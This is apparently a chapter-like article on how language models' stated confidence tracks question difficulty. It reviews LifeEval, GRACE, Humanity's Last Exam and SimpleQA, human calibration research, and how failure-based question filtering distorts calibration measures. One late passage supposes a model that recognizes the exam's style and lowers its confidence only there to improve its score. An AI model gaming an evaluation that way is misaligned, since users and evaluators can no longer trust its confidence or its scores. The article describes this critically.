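Michael and colleagues, who found an average overconfidence of 9 points, also looked for the hard-easy effect. They registered their analysis plan in advance. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, of which they classed five as reasoning models and six as chat models. The six question sets covered true-or-false trivia (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ), reading comprehension (SAT-EN), law-school logic problems (LSAT-AR), detecting false answers (HaluEval) and predicting human lifespan (LifeEval). The table shows their published results for each set, averaged across the 11 models.

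| Question set | Questions kept | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| BoolQ | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | 86 | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| LifeEval | 751 | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| HaluEval | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on the two sets with the highest accuracy and overconfident on the other four. Weighting these results by the number of questions gives a confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 72%. Michael and colleagues report higher figures, 88% and 79%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is 9 points in both cases. Almost all of the gap in the weighted results comes from BoolQ and HaluEval, which together supply two thirds of the questions. The gaps on the other four sets nearly cancel out. Giving each set equal weight would lower the overconfidence to 7 points.

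HaluEval also measures something different from the other sets. Michael and colleagues showed each model a ready-made answer, told the model it had written it, and asked for the probability that it was correct. About half the answers were deliberately false, so "accuracy" was 52% for every model regardless of ability. As with yes-or-no forecasts, the 17-point overconfidence shows only that the models accepted too many answers. Without HaluEval, the question-weighted overconfidence is 6 points.

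The logic problems show more clearly that confidence can vary much less than accuracy. Four models (DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) solved 95% to 97% of them, while the other seven solved only 29% to 45%. Mean confidence was 94% for the first group and 78% for the second. The groups therefore differed by 59 points in accuracy but only 16 points in confidence, and the weaker models were overconfident by 41 points on the same problems where the stronger ones were slightly underconfident.

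Difficulty cannot be the only cause of the differences between sets. The models were 10 points more confident on BoolQ than on SAT-EN, although they were right less often on BoolQ. On BoolQ they gave one probability for a true-or-false answer, while on SAT-EN they gave probabilities across four options. The sets also differ in subject and in how much text the model reads. To isolate the effect of difficulty, an evaluator needs questions that differ only in difficulty.

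### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval for this purpose. In a typical question, the model must guess the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, and state the probability that its guess is within five years of the truth. The 808 questions differ in the person's sex, the age already reached, and the margin, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

The true probability comes from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. For each sex *s* and age *j*, the tables give the chance $q_j(s)$ that someone who reaches that age dies before the next birthday. To die at 80, a man now aged 25 must survive 55 successive years and then die in the next one. So the probability that a guess *k* is within *r* years for someone of sex *s* who has reached age *a* is

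$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}\Bigl[\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr)\Bigr]q_i(s).$$

The product is the chance of surviving to age *i*, and the factor after it is the chance of dying at that age. Michael and colleagues compare the model's confidence with this probability rather than with any particular person's death, so chance outcomes add no noise. Their registered plan was instead to mark each guess as right or wrong.

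The same formula measures how hard each question is. For each combination of age, sex and margin, difficulty is 1 minus the best possible guess's probability of success. The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average, so the models' mean score of 53% is close to the maximum.

With a margin of one year, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models went from 24.6 points of overconfidence to 11.5 points of underconfidence on questions that differed only in the margin. Confidence rose by 46 points while the true probability rose by 82. That is a rise of 0.56 points in confidence for each point of true probability, close to the 0.5 in the formula at the start of this section.

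Models differ widely, which the average does not show. Michael and colleagues fitted a line to each model's overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means overconfidence is the same at every difficulty, and a slope near 1 means confidence does not change with difficulty. The table's last column gives the share of answers with strong evidence that the model was using the life tables.

| Model | Type | Score | Confidence | Slope | Use of tables |
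|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.09 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.19 | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.33 | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.19 | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 | 0% |
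| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.78 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.87 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.94 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 | 0% |

All the models except the smallest Llama guessed about equally well, so the differences in slope come from their confidence. The slope averages 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models, and the correlation between stated confidence and true probability averages 0.94 and 0.48, respectively. Claude Haiku 3 was about 80% confident on average, and its confidence hardly depended on whether its guess had to be within one year or 20 years of the right answer.

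Recall of the tables could explain part of this gap. The four models that used the tables most are all among the five with the smallest slopes. Michael and colleagues argue that exposure should raise both accuracy and confidence, so their analysis of overconfidence still holds. But the tables contain what a model needs to calculate the correct confidence, so a model that remembers them can be well calibrated here without being able to judge its own knowledge.

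To check for this, Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read all 8,261 answers and kept the 4,188 that showed no sign of the tables. The average slopes barely changed, at 0.20 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. This is weak evidence for the three models that used the tables most, because each had only 35 to 45 answers left, and o3's slope rose from 0.19 to 0.41. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better test because 692 of its answers remained. Its slope was still 0.18, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o, so at least one reasoning model responded well to difficulty without obvious help from the tables.

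LifeEval is also unusual in that you can tell how hard a question is by reading it. Guessing an age at death to within one year is obviously harder than guessing it to within 20. There is no such sign of difficulty in a trivia question with a false but plausible answer, and models may adjust their confidence much less for it.

### Newer models and other tests of difficulty

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on four categories of question that they defined in advance. Most models found the mathematics easy. The hardest category was meant to be unknowable. One question, for example, asks for the color of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on a particular day. The hard-easy effect predicts the most overconfidence here, but the best-calibrated models were modestly underconfident. They usually stated 25%,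 the figure for a random guess, yet were right considerably more often than that. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions.

These models could probably identify the questions as ones they could not answer, much as LifeEval's models had access to the margin. Flash-Lite was most overconfident on questions where a wrong answer can be mistaken for knowledge, while Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. However, the categories differ in more than difficulty and have only 50 questions each, so comparing them cannot establish whether newer models avoid the effect.

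The same tests compare reasoning effort more cleanly than LifeEval does, because GPT-5 has adjustable effort settings. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Reasoning beyond the low setting helped, though some of the gain may come from higher accuracy rather than better confidence figures.

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) varies difficulty within each question. Each of its 243 trivia questions has at least five sentences of clues to the same answer, and the clues get easier as the question goes on. Teams compete to interrupt with the right answer, so they have to judge when they know enough. One question begins with an artist who cloned a body part from a relative's genetic material and ends by asking which portraits a Dutch painter made of himself with a bandaged ear. GPT-4o interrupted early with "Rodin statues", while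 a human team waited and correctly named Van Gogh's self-portraits.

Seventeen human teams and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct) played 93 matches. Compared with people, the models were most overconfident early in the questions, when the clues were hardest. In a separate survey, 15 players guessed after every clue, which let Sung and colleagues compare confidence while controlling for accuracy. On most questions, people were more than 50% likely to interrupt when their current guess was right, while the models were less than 45% likely. As clues accumulated, people also became more willing to interrupt with a right answer, while models became less willing.

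This fits the idea that confidence responds too little to difficulty, but the models' early interruptions may have another cause. A model interrupted when its confidence passed a threshold, and Sung and colleagues had set the thresholds using older trivia questions that weren't written to mislead models. The new questions were written to defeat GPT-3.5, a kind of selection that the next section covers. A threshold that works on ordinary questions will trigger too early on misleading ones. Michael and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much each added clue reduces difficulty, so GRACE can be used to rank the stages of a question from hard to easy, but it can't be used to calculate a slope like LifeEval's.

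### When the answers themselves define difficulty

The main objection to research on the hard-easy effect is that the way researchers decide which questions are hard can produce the effect. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 70% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right. An evaluator then labels the 30 it got wrong as hard and the 70 it got right as easy. The model's accuracy is zero on the hard questions, so it is overconfident by 70 points. On the easy ones its accuracy is 100%, so it is underconfident by 30 points. This looks like a large hard-easy effect, but the evaluator created it by sorting the questions by outcome. If the evaluator had split the questions in half at random before scoring, overconfidence would be close to zero in both halves.

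Sung and colleagues' summary that models are overconfident in wrong answers and underconfident in right ones would be true of any model that is ever unsure. Their comparison of models with people is more informative, because both sets of answers are sorted into right and wrong in the same way.

In a common, milder version of the error, researchers give several tests, call those with low scores hard, and find that people were overconfident on them. Juslin and colleagues give an example of four tests on which someone's confidence and true ability are both exactly 75%. By luck, the observed scores are 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. Overconfidence is then −5, +5, −5 and +5 points, which correlates perfectly with the scores even though the four tests are equally hard.

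Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, gives the general algebra. Let *d* be the share of right answers on a test and *f* the mean confidence, so that overconfidence is *f* − *d*. Its covariance with the score is

$$\operatorname{cov}(d,f-d)=\operatorname{cov}(d,f)-\operatorname{var}(d).$$

A negative covariance between overconfidence and score is a hard-easy effect, and it occurs whenever mean confidence varies less between tests than scores do. If a person is perfectly calibrated on every question, their score *d* equals their mean confidence *f* plus luck *ε*, so their overconfidence, *f* − *d*, is −*ε*. Good luck raises the score and lowers overconfidence by the same amount. Someone who chooses confidence levels without reading the questions also shows the effect, because *f* is then unrelated to *d*. Merkle concludes that almost everyone will show it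 in realistic experiments, so its presence does not help distinguish good judges from bad ones.

This conclusion depends on an assumption that Merkle makes for simplicity, which is that the tests draw on the same pool of questions and differ in difficulty only by chance. When tests really do differ, the size of the artifact depends on how much of the variation in scores is luck. For a perfectly calibrated model, the slope of overconfidence against the score is approximately

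$$-\frac{\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)}{\operatorname{var}(f)+\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

If all the tests are equally hard, var(*f*) is zero and the slope is −1, as in the four-test example. If half the tests have a true accuracy of 50% and half of 95%, the slope is about −0.13 with 20 questions per test and −0.003 with 1,000. Using observed scores to decide which tests are harder therefore causes little distortion when the tests are large and differ widely in difficulty.

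Juslin and colleagues measured how much of the effect in humans remains when luck is removed. They collected results from 130 groups of participants who had answered two-option questions. For each extra point of accuracy, overconfidence fell by 0.53 points in the 35 groups whose questions were randomly sampled from a defined subject, and by 0.72 points in the other 95. They had the raw data for 17 of the random samples, where overconfidence fell by 0.63 points. They split the questions in each of these samples into two sets and used one to measure difficulty and the other to measure overconfidence, so that luck in one set could not affect the other. This reduced the fall to 0.42 points.

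Juslin and colleagues also corrected for random error at the ends of the confidence scale. Together with the split, this reduced the slope to −0.20, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. They caution that combining corrections also means combining their assumptions. Unlike the split, the second correction estimates what people would have said without random error, which matters to a psychologist looking for a bias in reasoning. Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to mean something different by the word from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. Someone using a language model sees only its stated confidence, and is misled if that figure is too high on hard questions, even when random error is the cause. Evaluators should therefore correct for luck in the scores but not for error in the stated confidence.

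As early as 1976, *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips) included a chart comparing calibration on separate hard and easy tests with calibration on hard and easy subsets of a single test. Among the studies of language models, LifeEval meets the requirement best, because life tables determine both the difficulty of each question and the probability that a guess is right, so chance affects neither. The categories used by ffrench-Constant and colleagues and the order of the clues in GRACE were also fixed before the tested models answered.

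Michael and colleagues' comparison of their other question sets does not strictly meet this requirement, since they identified the hard sets from the models' accuracy and describe that analysis as post hoc. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because even on the 86 logic problems the standard error of one model's accuracy is about 5 points, and the seven weaker models were overconfident by an average of 41 points. The differences in format and subject between the sets are a more serious problem. Where no outside measure like a life table exists, evaluators can split the questions as Juslin and colleagues did, or estimate difficulty from other models' answers with item response theory, which a later section covers.

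### What a responsiveness slope adds

The responsiveness slope is the change in mean confidence for each point of change in accuracy. If confidence is *a* + *b* × accuracy, then *b* is the slope, and

$$\text{overconfidence}=a-(1-b)\times\text{accuracy}.$$

When *b* is 1, overconfidence is the same on every mix of questions, so one average describes it fully. When *b* is 0.5, each 10-point drop in accuracy adds 5 points of overconfidence. Reporting both *a* and *b*, rather than a single average, lets readers estimate a model's overconfidence on a harder or easier mix than the one in the test.

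On LifeEval, where most models scored close to the maximum, responsiveness is roughly 1 minus the slope in the table, or about 0.4 for GPT-4o and 0.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o looks better on average, with an overconfidence of 5 points against Flash's 10. But the fitted lines predict that GPT-4o would be overconfident by about 33 points on questions where the best guess succeeds 10% of the time, and underconfident by about 15 points where it succeeds 90% of the time. Flash would be overconfident by about 19 points on the harder questions and 3 on the easier ones. GPT-4o's better average comes largely from its overconfidence on hard questions cancelling its underconfidence on easy ones, and a harder set of questions would reverse the ranking.

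The slope can stay low even after an evaluator corrects a model's calibration. In the earlier example of random error, answers with 90% confidence were right 82.5% of the time and answers with 60% confidence were right 67.5% of the time. Replacing the stated confidences with these frequencies makes the model perfectly calibrated on the even mix, with an ECE of zero. But its mean confidence is now 79% on the easy questions and 71% on the hard ones, while its accuracy is still 90% and 60%. The correction lowers the slope from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the model's overconfidence on a set of only hard questions from 7.5 points to 11.

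The slope also depends on the kind of question. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a responsiveness of about 0.8 on LifeEval and showed almost no sign of using the tables. On the logic problems, its mean stated confidence was 81%, but it solved 42% of them. It adjusted its confidence well when the question gave the width of the margin, but showed little sign of lowering it when its reasoning had failed.

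## Questions picked because people or models get them wrong

In the early 1990s, psychologists disagreed about whether people are overconfident or whether researchers had been asking them misleading questions. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, blamed the questions. People rarely know whether Solingen or Heidelberg has more inhabitants, so they rely on cues, such as whether a city has a team in the Bundesliga, Germany's top soccer league. Among West German cities of more than 100,000 people, if only one city in a pair had a team, it was the larger one 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this pattern will choose the city with the team and be about 91% confident. They will be well calibrated if the pairs are chosen at random, but overconfident if a quiz writer has looked for pairs in which the smaller city has the team.

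Quiz writers often look for questions that people get wrong. Whether New York or Rome is farther north is a good quiz question because almost everyone wrongly says New York. Nobody would bother to ask the same about Berlin and Rome, because the answer is obvious.

To test this explanation, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 of the 65 large West German cities at random and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. They rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, with 97 new students and a new random draw of 21 cities, the researchers explicitly told the students that X% of the answers they gave X% confidence should be right.

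| Questions | Experiment | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random city pairs | 1 | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| General knowledge | 1 | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 |
| Random city pairs | 2 | 78.1% | 75.3% | +2.8 |
| General knowledge | 2 | 71.6% | 56.2% | +15.4 |

On average, overconfidence nearly disappeared on the random pairs of cities. Students in the first experiment who said they were certain were right 90.8% of the time about cities and 72.4% of the time on general knowledge. So they were still overconfident about cities when they said they were certain, but underconfidence at lower confidence levels offset this. Random error in stated confidence would produce this pattern.

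Gigerenzer and colleagues tested whether the subject matter explained why people were not overconfident on the city questions. They picked 50 of the city pairs to match the general-knowledge questions in difficulty. People were about as overconfident on these pairs as on the general-knowledge questions, so the subject matter is unlikely to be the reason. But the researchers measured difficulty by the share of right answers, and selecting questions by outcome can make even calibrated people look overconfident. The test shows that selection can produce overconfidence, but it cannot establish whether the general-knowledge questions were misleading or merely hard.

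An older study of basketball predictions, Ronis and Yates (1987), gives some independent support. People were right more often on general-knowledge questions than on predictions of upcoming games, yet they were more overconfident on the general-knowledge questions, which is the reverse of the hard-easy effect. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that nobody can pick games for being misleading before they are played.

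### Misleading or just hard?

Griffin and Tversky (1992) objected that the random city pairs were much easier than the general-knowledge questions (72% accuracy against 53%), so the hard-easy effect could explain the whole difference. They tested people on three topics about American states and found overconfidence. Accuracy was 68% for population, 51% for voting rates and 49% for education levels. Several groups, including Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, later reported overconfidence on other difficult sets.

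Griffin and Tversky also had their own explanation, which Tversky (1992) summarizes in *Decision Under Conflict*. People focus on how strong the evidence looks and pay too little attention to how reliable it is. For example, a warm letter of recommendation makes them confident even if they have little reason to trust the writer. They are therefore overconfident when the evidence is striking but unreliable, and underconfident when it is reliable but unremarkable. On this account, people should be overconfident about voting rates even if the researcher picks the states at random, because a strong impression of a state may be a poor guide to its turnout.

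Nobody could separate the effects of difficulty and selection with only a few sets of questions. By 2000, Juslin and colleagues had enough data to try. Of the 130 groups in their survey, 35 had answered random samples of questions and 95 had answered questions picked by researchers. Juslin's 1994 experiments were among those that had found almost no overconfidence on random samples. Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds of question, but accuracy was 64% on the picked questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point, respectively. Picking the questions had lowered people's accuracy without lowering their confidence, as Gigerenzer and colleagues would predict.

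To control for difficulty, Juslin and colleagues matched picked and random question sets that had the same accuracy, using only sets below 70%. Both groups averaged 65% accuracy. Overconfidence was 10 points on the picked questions and 5 points on the random ones, so both sides of the dispute were partly right. Difficulty does not explain the whole difference, but hard questions produce some overconfidence even when nobody has picked them for being misleading. If Juslin and colleagues' estimate of random error in people's stated confidence is right, that error accounts for about 2 of the remaining 5 points.

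The comparison may understate the effect of selection. Juslin and colleagues counted a set as picked unless the study described drawing questions at random from a defined class, so some of the "picked" sets may have been nearly random. On the other hand, about half of the random samples came from their own laboratory, though other laboratories got similar results.

### Two benchmarks that keep what models get wrong

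Some benchmark makers use a rule to select questions that models get wrong, whereas quiz writers may choose misleading questions without noticing. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, contributors submitted questions that several leading models then tried to answer. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety sent an exact-answer question to human reviewers only if the models failed to solve it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and two rounds of human review cut these to the final set, which now has 2,500.

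Other rules also favored questions that models got wrong. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding answer choices. They also offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, which gave contributors a reason to keep rewriting a question until the models failed.

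In April 2025, Scale AI announced another round of removals, aimed at questions that are easy to look up. It flagged questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool but incorrectly without one, then removed those whose answers human auditors could easily find online. This removed more questions that some AI system had answered correctly.

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, was filtered less strictly than *Humanity's Last Exam*. Question writers saw four answers to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. GPT-4o still answered about 38% of the final questions correctly, compared with 2.7% on *Humanity's Last Exam*.

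On both benchmarks, models' stated confidence is far higher than their accuracy. OpenAI's calibration plots show this for SimpleQA. Scale AI asked models for their confidence in the same way on *Humanity's Last Exam* and reported these results, where calibration error is again the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy on a scale of 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
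| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 80 |

Newer models are more accurate and have lower calibration error. On Scale AI's leaderboard in November 2026, the top model answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39. The next two each answered about 46% correctly, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51. Every model with an accuracy below 10% had a calibration error of at least 69.

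A model's mean confidence can exceed its accuracy by no more than its root-mean-square calibration error. Adding the accuracy and calibration error columns therefore gives the highest mean confidence the model could have had, which is about 92% for GPT-4o. Its actual mean confidence was probably close to that, because an error as large as 89 requires high confidence on nearly every question.

### What a failure filter does to a calibrated model

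Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence, so 800 answers are right and 200 are wrong. A filter keeps all the questions it got wrong but only a tenth of those it got right. The model got 80 of the remaining 280 questions right, an accuracy of 29%. It looks overconfident by 51 percentage points, although it was calibrated on the original 1,000.

In general, if the model's confidence is *c* and the filter keeps a share *k* of the right answers, accuracy on the remaining questions is

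$$\frac{ck}{ck+(1-c)}.$$

The filter multiplies the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, by *k*. At 80% confidence the odds are 4 to 1, and a *k* of 0.1 turns them into 0.4 to 1. The table gives the accuracy a calibrated model would appear to have with different filters.

| Stated confidence | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 80% | 67% | 29% | 4% |
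| 90% | 82% | 47% | 8% |
| 95% | 90% | 66% | 16% |
| 99% | 98% | 91% | 50% |

The distortion is greatest in the upper middle of the scale. For a given *k*, the gap between confidence and accuracy is largest when *c* is 1/(1 + √*k*), where it equals

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{k}}{1+\sqrt{k}}.$$

With a *k* of 0.1, the largest gap is 52 points, at a confidence of 76%. A filter alone can give a calibrated model an error of 50 points only if *k* is 1/9 or less. For an error of 89 points, the filter would have to keep no more than about one right answer in 300.

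The formula assumes that the model gives the same answer in the filter and in the test, but the answers often differ because they are randomly sampled. Scale AI says this inconsistency is why models get any of the exam's questions right. If every answer were an independent draw with an 80% chance of being right, the model would still have an 80% chance of correctly answering a question it had missed once. The filter would then have no effect on calibration at that level of confidence.

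Even so, the filter would raise the share of hard questions. If the four answers were independent and equally accurate, SimpleQA's rule would keep 94% of questions where each answer had a 50% chance of being right, 59% where the chance was 80%, and 19% where it was 95%. A model whose confidence varies too little with difficulty would therefore look more overconfident on the filtered set.

In practice, some errors are random and others recur. A model that has learned a false date will probably repeat it, so a filter based on its earlier answer will reliably catch that error. *k* is therefore best defined as the fraction of questions the filter keeps among those the model gets right in the test, divided by the fraction it keeps among those the model gets wrong. With this definition, the formula also applies to models that weren't used in the filtering.

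### The forecaster's dilemma

Choosing questions because people or models get them wrong is an example of a general problem with selecting cases by outcome. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how the public judges forecasters mainly after disasters. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were later acquitted. If forecasts get attention only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a good strategy.

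Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 forecasts of a quantity that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One third of the variance comes from a component that a skilled forecaster can know in advance, and the rest is chance. The "perfect" forecaster uses the known component correctly, and the "unconditional" forecaster knows only the overall distribution. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives their errors on all cases and on cases where the outcome was above 1.64, the largest 5%. The logarithmic score has its sign reversed, so lower is better in every column.

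| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, largest 5% | Logarithmic score, all cases | Logarithmic score, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist, whose forecasts have a large constant bias, is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest outcomes. Those outcomes usually owe a lot to chance, which nobody could have forecast, so even the perfect forecast tends to be too low. For example, when the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high.

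Selecting questions by the model's stated confidence does not distort measured calibration, because calibration has to hold at every confidence level. A calibrated language model will pass a test that includes only answers given with at least 90% confidence, and also one that includes only answers given with less than 60%. But if an evaluator keeps only the wrong answers, any model that gave one of them more than 0% confidence will fail.

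The mathematics of the dilemma also contains the filter formula. Suppose an evaluator multiplies each score by a weight *w*(*y*) that depends on the outcome *y*. If the true distribution of outcomes is *g*(*y*), the forecast with the best expected score is

$$f(y)=\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}.$$

For an answer that is either right or wrong, with a weight of *k* for right and 1 for wrong, this formula gives *ck*/(*ck* + 1 − *c*). A model that believes it has an 80% chance of being right should therefore state 29% to get the best expected score on a filtered benchmark. Even proper scoring rules such as the Brier score stop rewarding honest probabilities once the outcome affects which questions count.

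The distortion is smaller when outcomes are more predictable. Lerch and colleagues found that when chance played a small enough part in their simulation, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extreme cases. The filter also has less effect on questions whose answers are more predictable. With a *k* of 0.1, a calibrated model's accuracy at 99% confidence is still 91%.

To emphasize extreme events without this distortion, Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that use every case but give more weight to the part of the forecast that concerns high values. One of these scores gave the perfect forecaster 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575, which restores the right order. Such scores need forecasts that cover a range of values, so they can't be applied directly to answers that are simply right or wrong. But the main requirement, that the evaluator score the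 cases that turned out well along with those that did not, still applies.

### Should a calibrated model recognize hard questions?

Scale AI reasonably argues that low accuracy does not excuse poor calibration, because models should recognize their uncertainty on such difficult questions. For example, one exam question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A model can identify this as obscure without knowing that anyone filtered the questions. Filtering can create a large error only where the model was already fairly confident. If the model gives 10% confidence and *k* is 0.1, its accuracy will be about 1%, an error of only 9 percentage points.

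The exam's own figures allow a rough test of whether the filter alone could explain such confidence. If GPT-4o were calibrated on all 70,000 attempts, wrong answers given at 90% confidence could make up at most 10% of those attempts. About 19% of all attempts passed the filter, and GPT-4o got 97% of the exam's questions wrong. If the final questions are typical of those that passed, its wrong answers on questions that passed amount to about 18% of all attempts. A calibrated GPT-4o could have averaged at most 82% confidence on those wrong answers, even if it had been right on every rejected attempt. Its actual average was probably around 90%, so the filter is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

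This test has weaknesses. The 70,000 attempts include several versions of the same question, and human reviewers may have preferred questions that sound answerable. More importantly, experts wrote all the questions to defeat models, so the amount of overconfidence on all the questions they submitted may differ from the amount on questions people normally ask chatbots.

The same calculation gives a different result for GPT-5, which had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50. Suppose a model states 75% on every attempt and is right 75% of the time. With a *k* of 1/9, its accuracy on the questions that pass would be 25% and its error 50 points, almost the same as GPT-5's. For 19% of attempts to pass, the older models would have to fail on about 56% of the attempts that this model gets wrong and 6% of those it gets right. That is possible, but these figures don't make it more likely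 than real overconfidence, so we can't tell from GPT-5's exam score which explanation is correct.

Scale AI also assumes in its reply that a model can allow for the filter as well as for visible difficulty. The students in Konstanz show what this would involve. After each block of 50 questions, they estimated how many they had answered correctly. On general knowledge, their estimates averaged about 1 question too low, even though their confidence in individual answers was almost 14 points too high. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest this is because people judge a whole quiz by their experience of quizzes, which tend to be difficult, but judge a single question by what they know of its subject.

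On the random city pairs, the same students underestimated their number of right answers by about 9 in every 50. They had apparently lowered their estimates to allow for tricky questions, even though these pairs were chosen at random. Gigerenzer and colleagues also warned half of the students that people usually overestimate their knowledge, but this made no measurable difference to their confidence in individual answers.

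A language model would face the same trade-off. Suppose it has an 80% chance of being right on a certain kind of question in ordinary use and a 29% chance on the filtered ones, and cannot distinguish between them. If it gives 29% confidence on both, it will be calibrated on the benchmark but underconfident by 51 points in ordinary use. If it recognizes the style of the exam and lowers its confidence only there, its score will improve, but its confidence will be no more reliable for users. So Scale AI's reply is right about difficulty that a model can detect from the question, but not about filtering that it can't detect.

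### Models released after the filter

The effect can also distort the measured calibration of a model released after the filtering, even though that model had no part in choosing the questions. The model is unaffected only if its *k* is 1, meaning that, among questions on which it states the same confidence, the older models failed equally often on those it gets right and those it gets wrong.

New models are likely to share many errors with older ones, because they learn from much of the same text and misleading questions tend to mislead them in similar ways. Suppose a new model is calibrated and states 80% confidence on a group of questions. The filter keeps only the questions that every older model failed, which are 90% of those the new model gets wrong and 45% of those it gets right. Then *k*, the ratio of the second rate to the first, is 0.5, and the new model's accuracy on the filtered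 questions is 67%. It is overconfident there by 13 points, compared with 51 points if *k* were 0.1. The effect should shrink as new models come to share fewer errors with the old ones, but it may not disappear. Questions with wrong answer keys also tend to pass the filter, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, and better models will not remove that part of the effect.

Calibration errors on the leaderboard have fallen from above 80 points for most of the early models to between 20 and 51 points for models with an accuracy above 40%. This is consistent with the more accurate models partly escaping the effect of the question selection. But better calibration would also produce this trend, and so would higher accuracy with no change in confidence. For example, a model that always states 90% confidence has an error of 85 points when its accuracy is 5% and 40 points when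 its accuracy is 50%.

Comparing models with similar accuracy gives somewhat better evidence. Scale AI lists two models with about 46% accuracy. One had a calibration error of 20 and a mean confidence of at most 67%. The other had an error of 51 and was probably far more confident. Two models lower on the list had accuracies of 20% and 22%, with errors of 34 and 72. The models in each pair answered the same filtered questions, so the filter is unlikely to explain differences this large, although *k* can vary between models.

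These comparisons still do not show which model is better calibrated in ordinary use. On a filtered set, a model benefits from lower confidence whether or not that confidence is justified on other questions, much as the extremist benefited from a bias of 2.5. The model with an error of 20 may be well calibrated in general, or it may be underconfident on easier questions.

New filters can also bring back any distortion that newer models had escaped. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, an updated edition of the exam, which replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private reserve. If the organizers judged questions to be easy because recent models answered them correctly, the new version is also skewed toward questions those models get wrong.

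### What unfiltered questions would show

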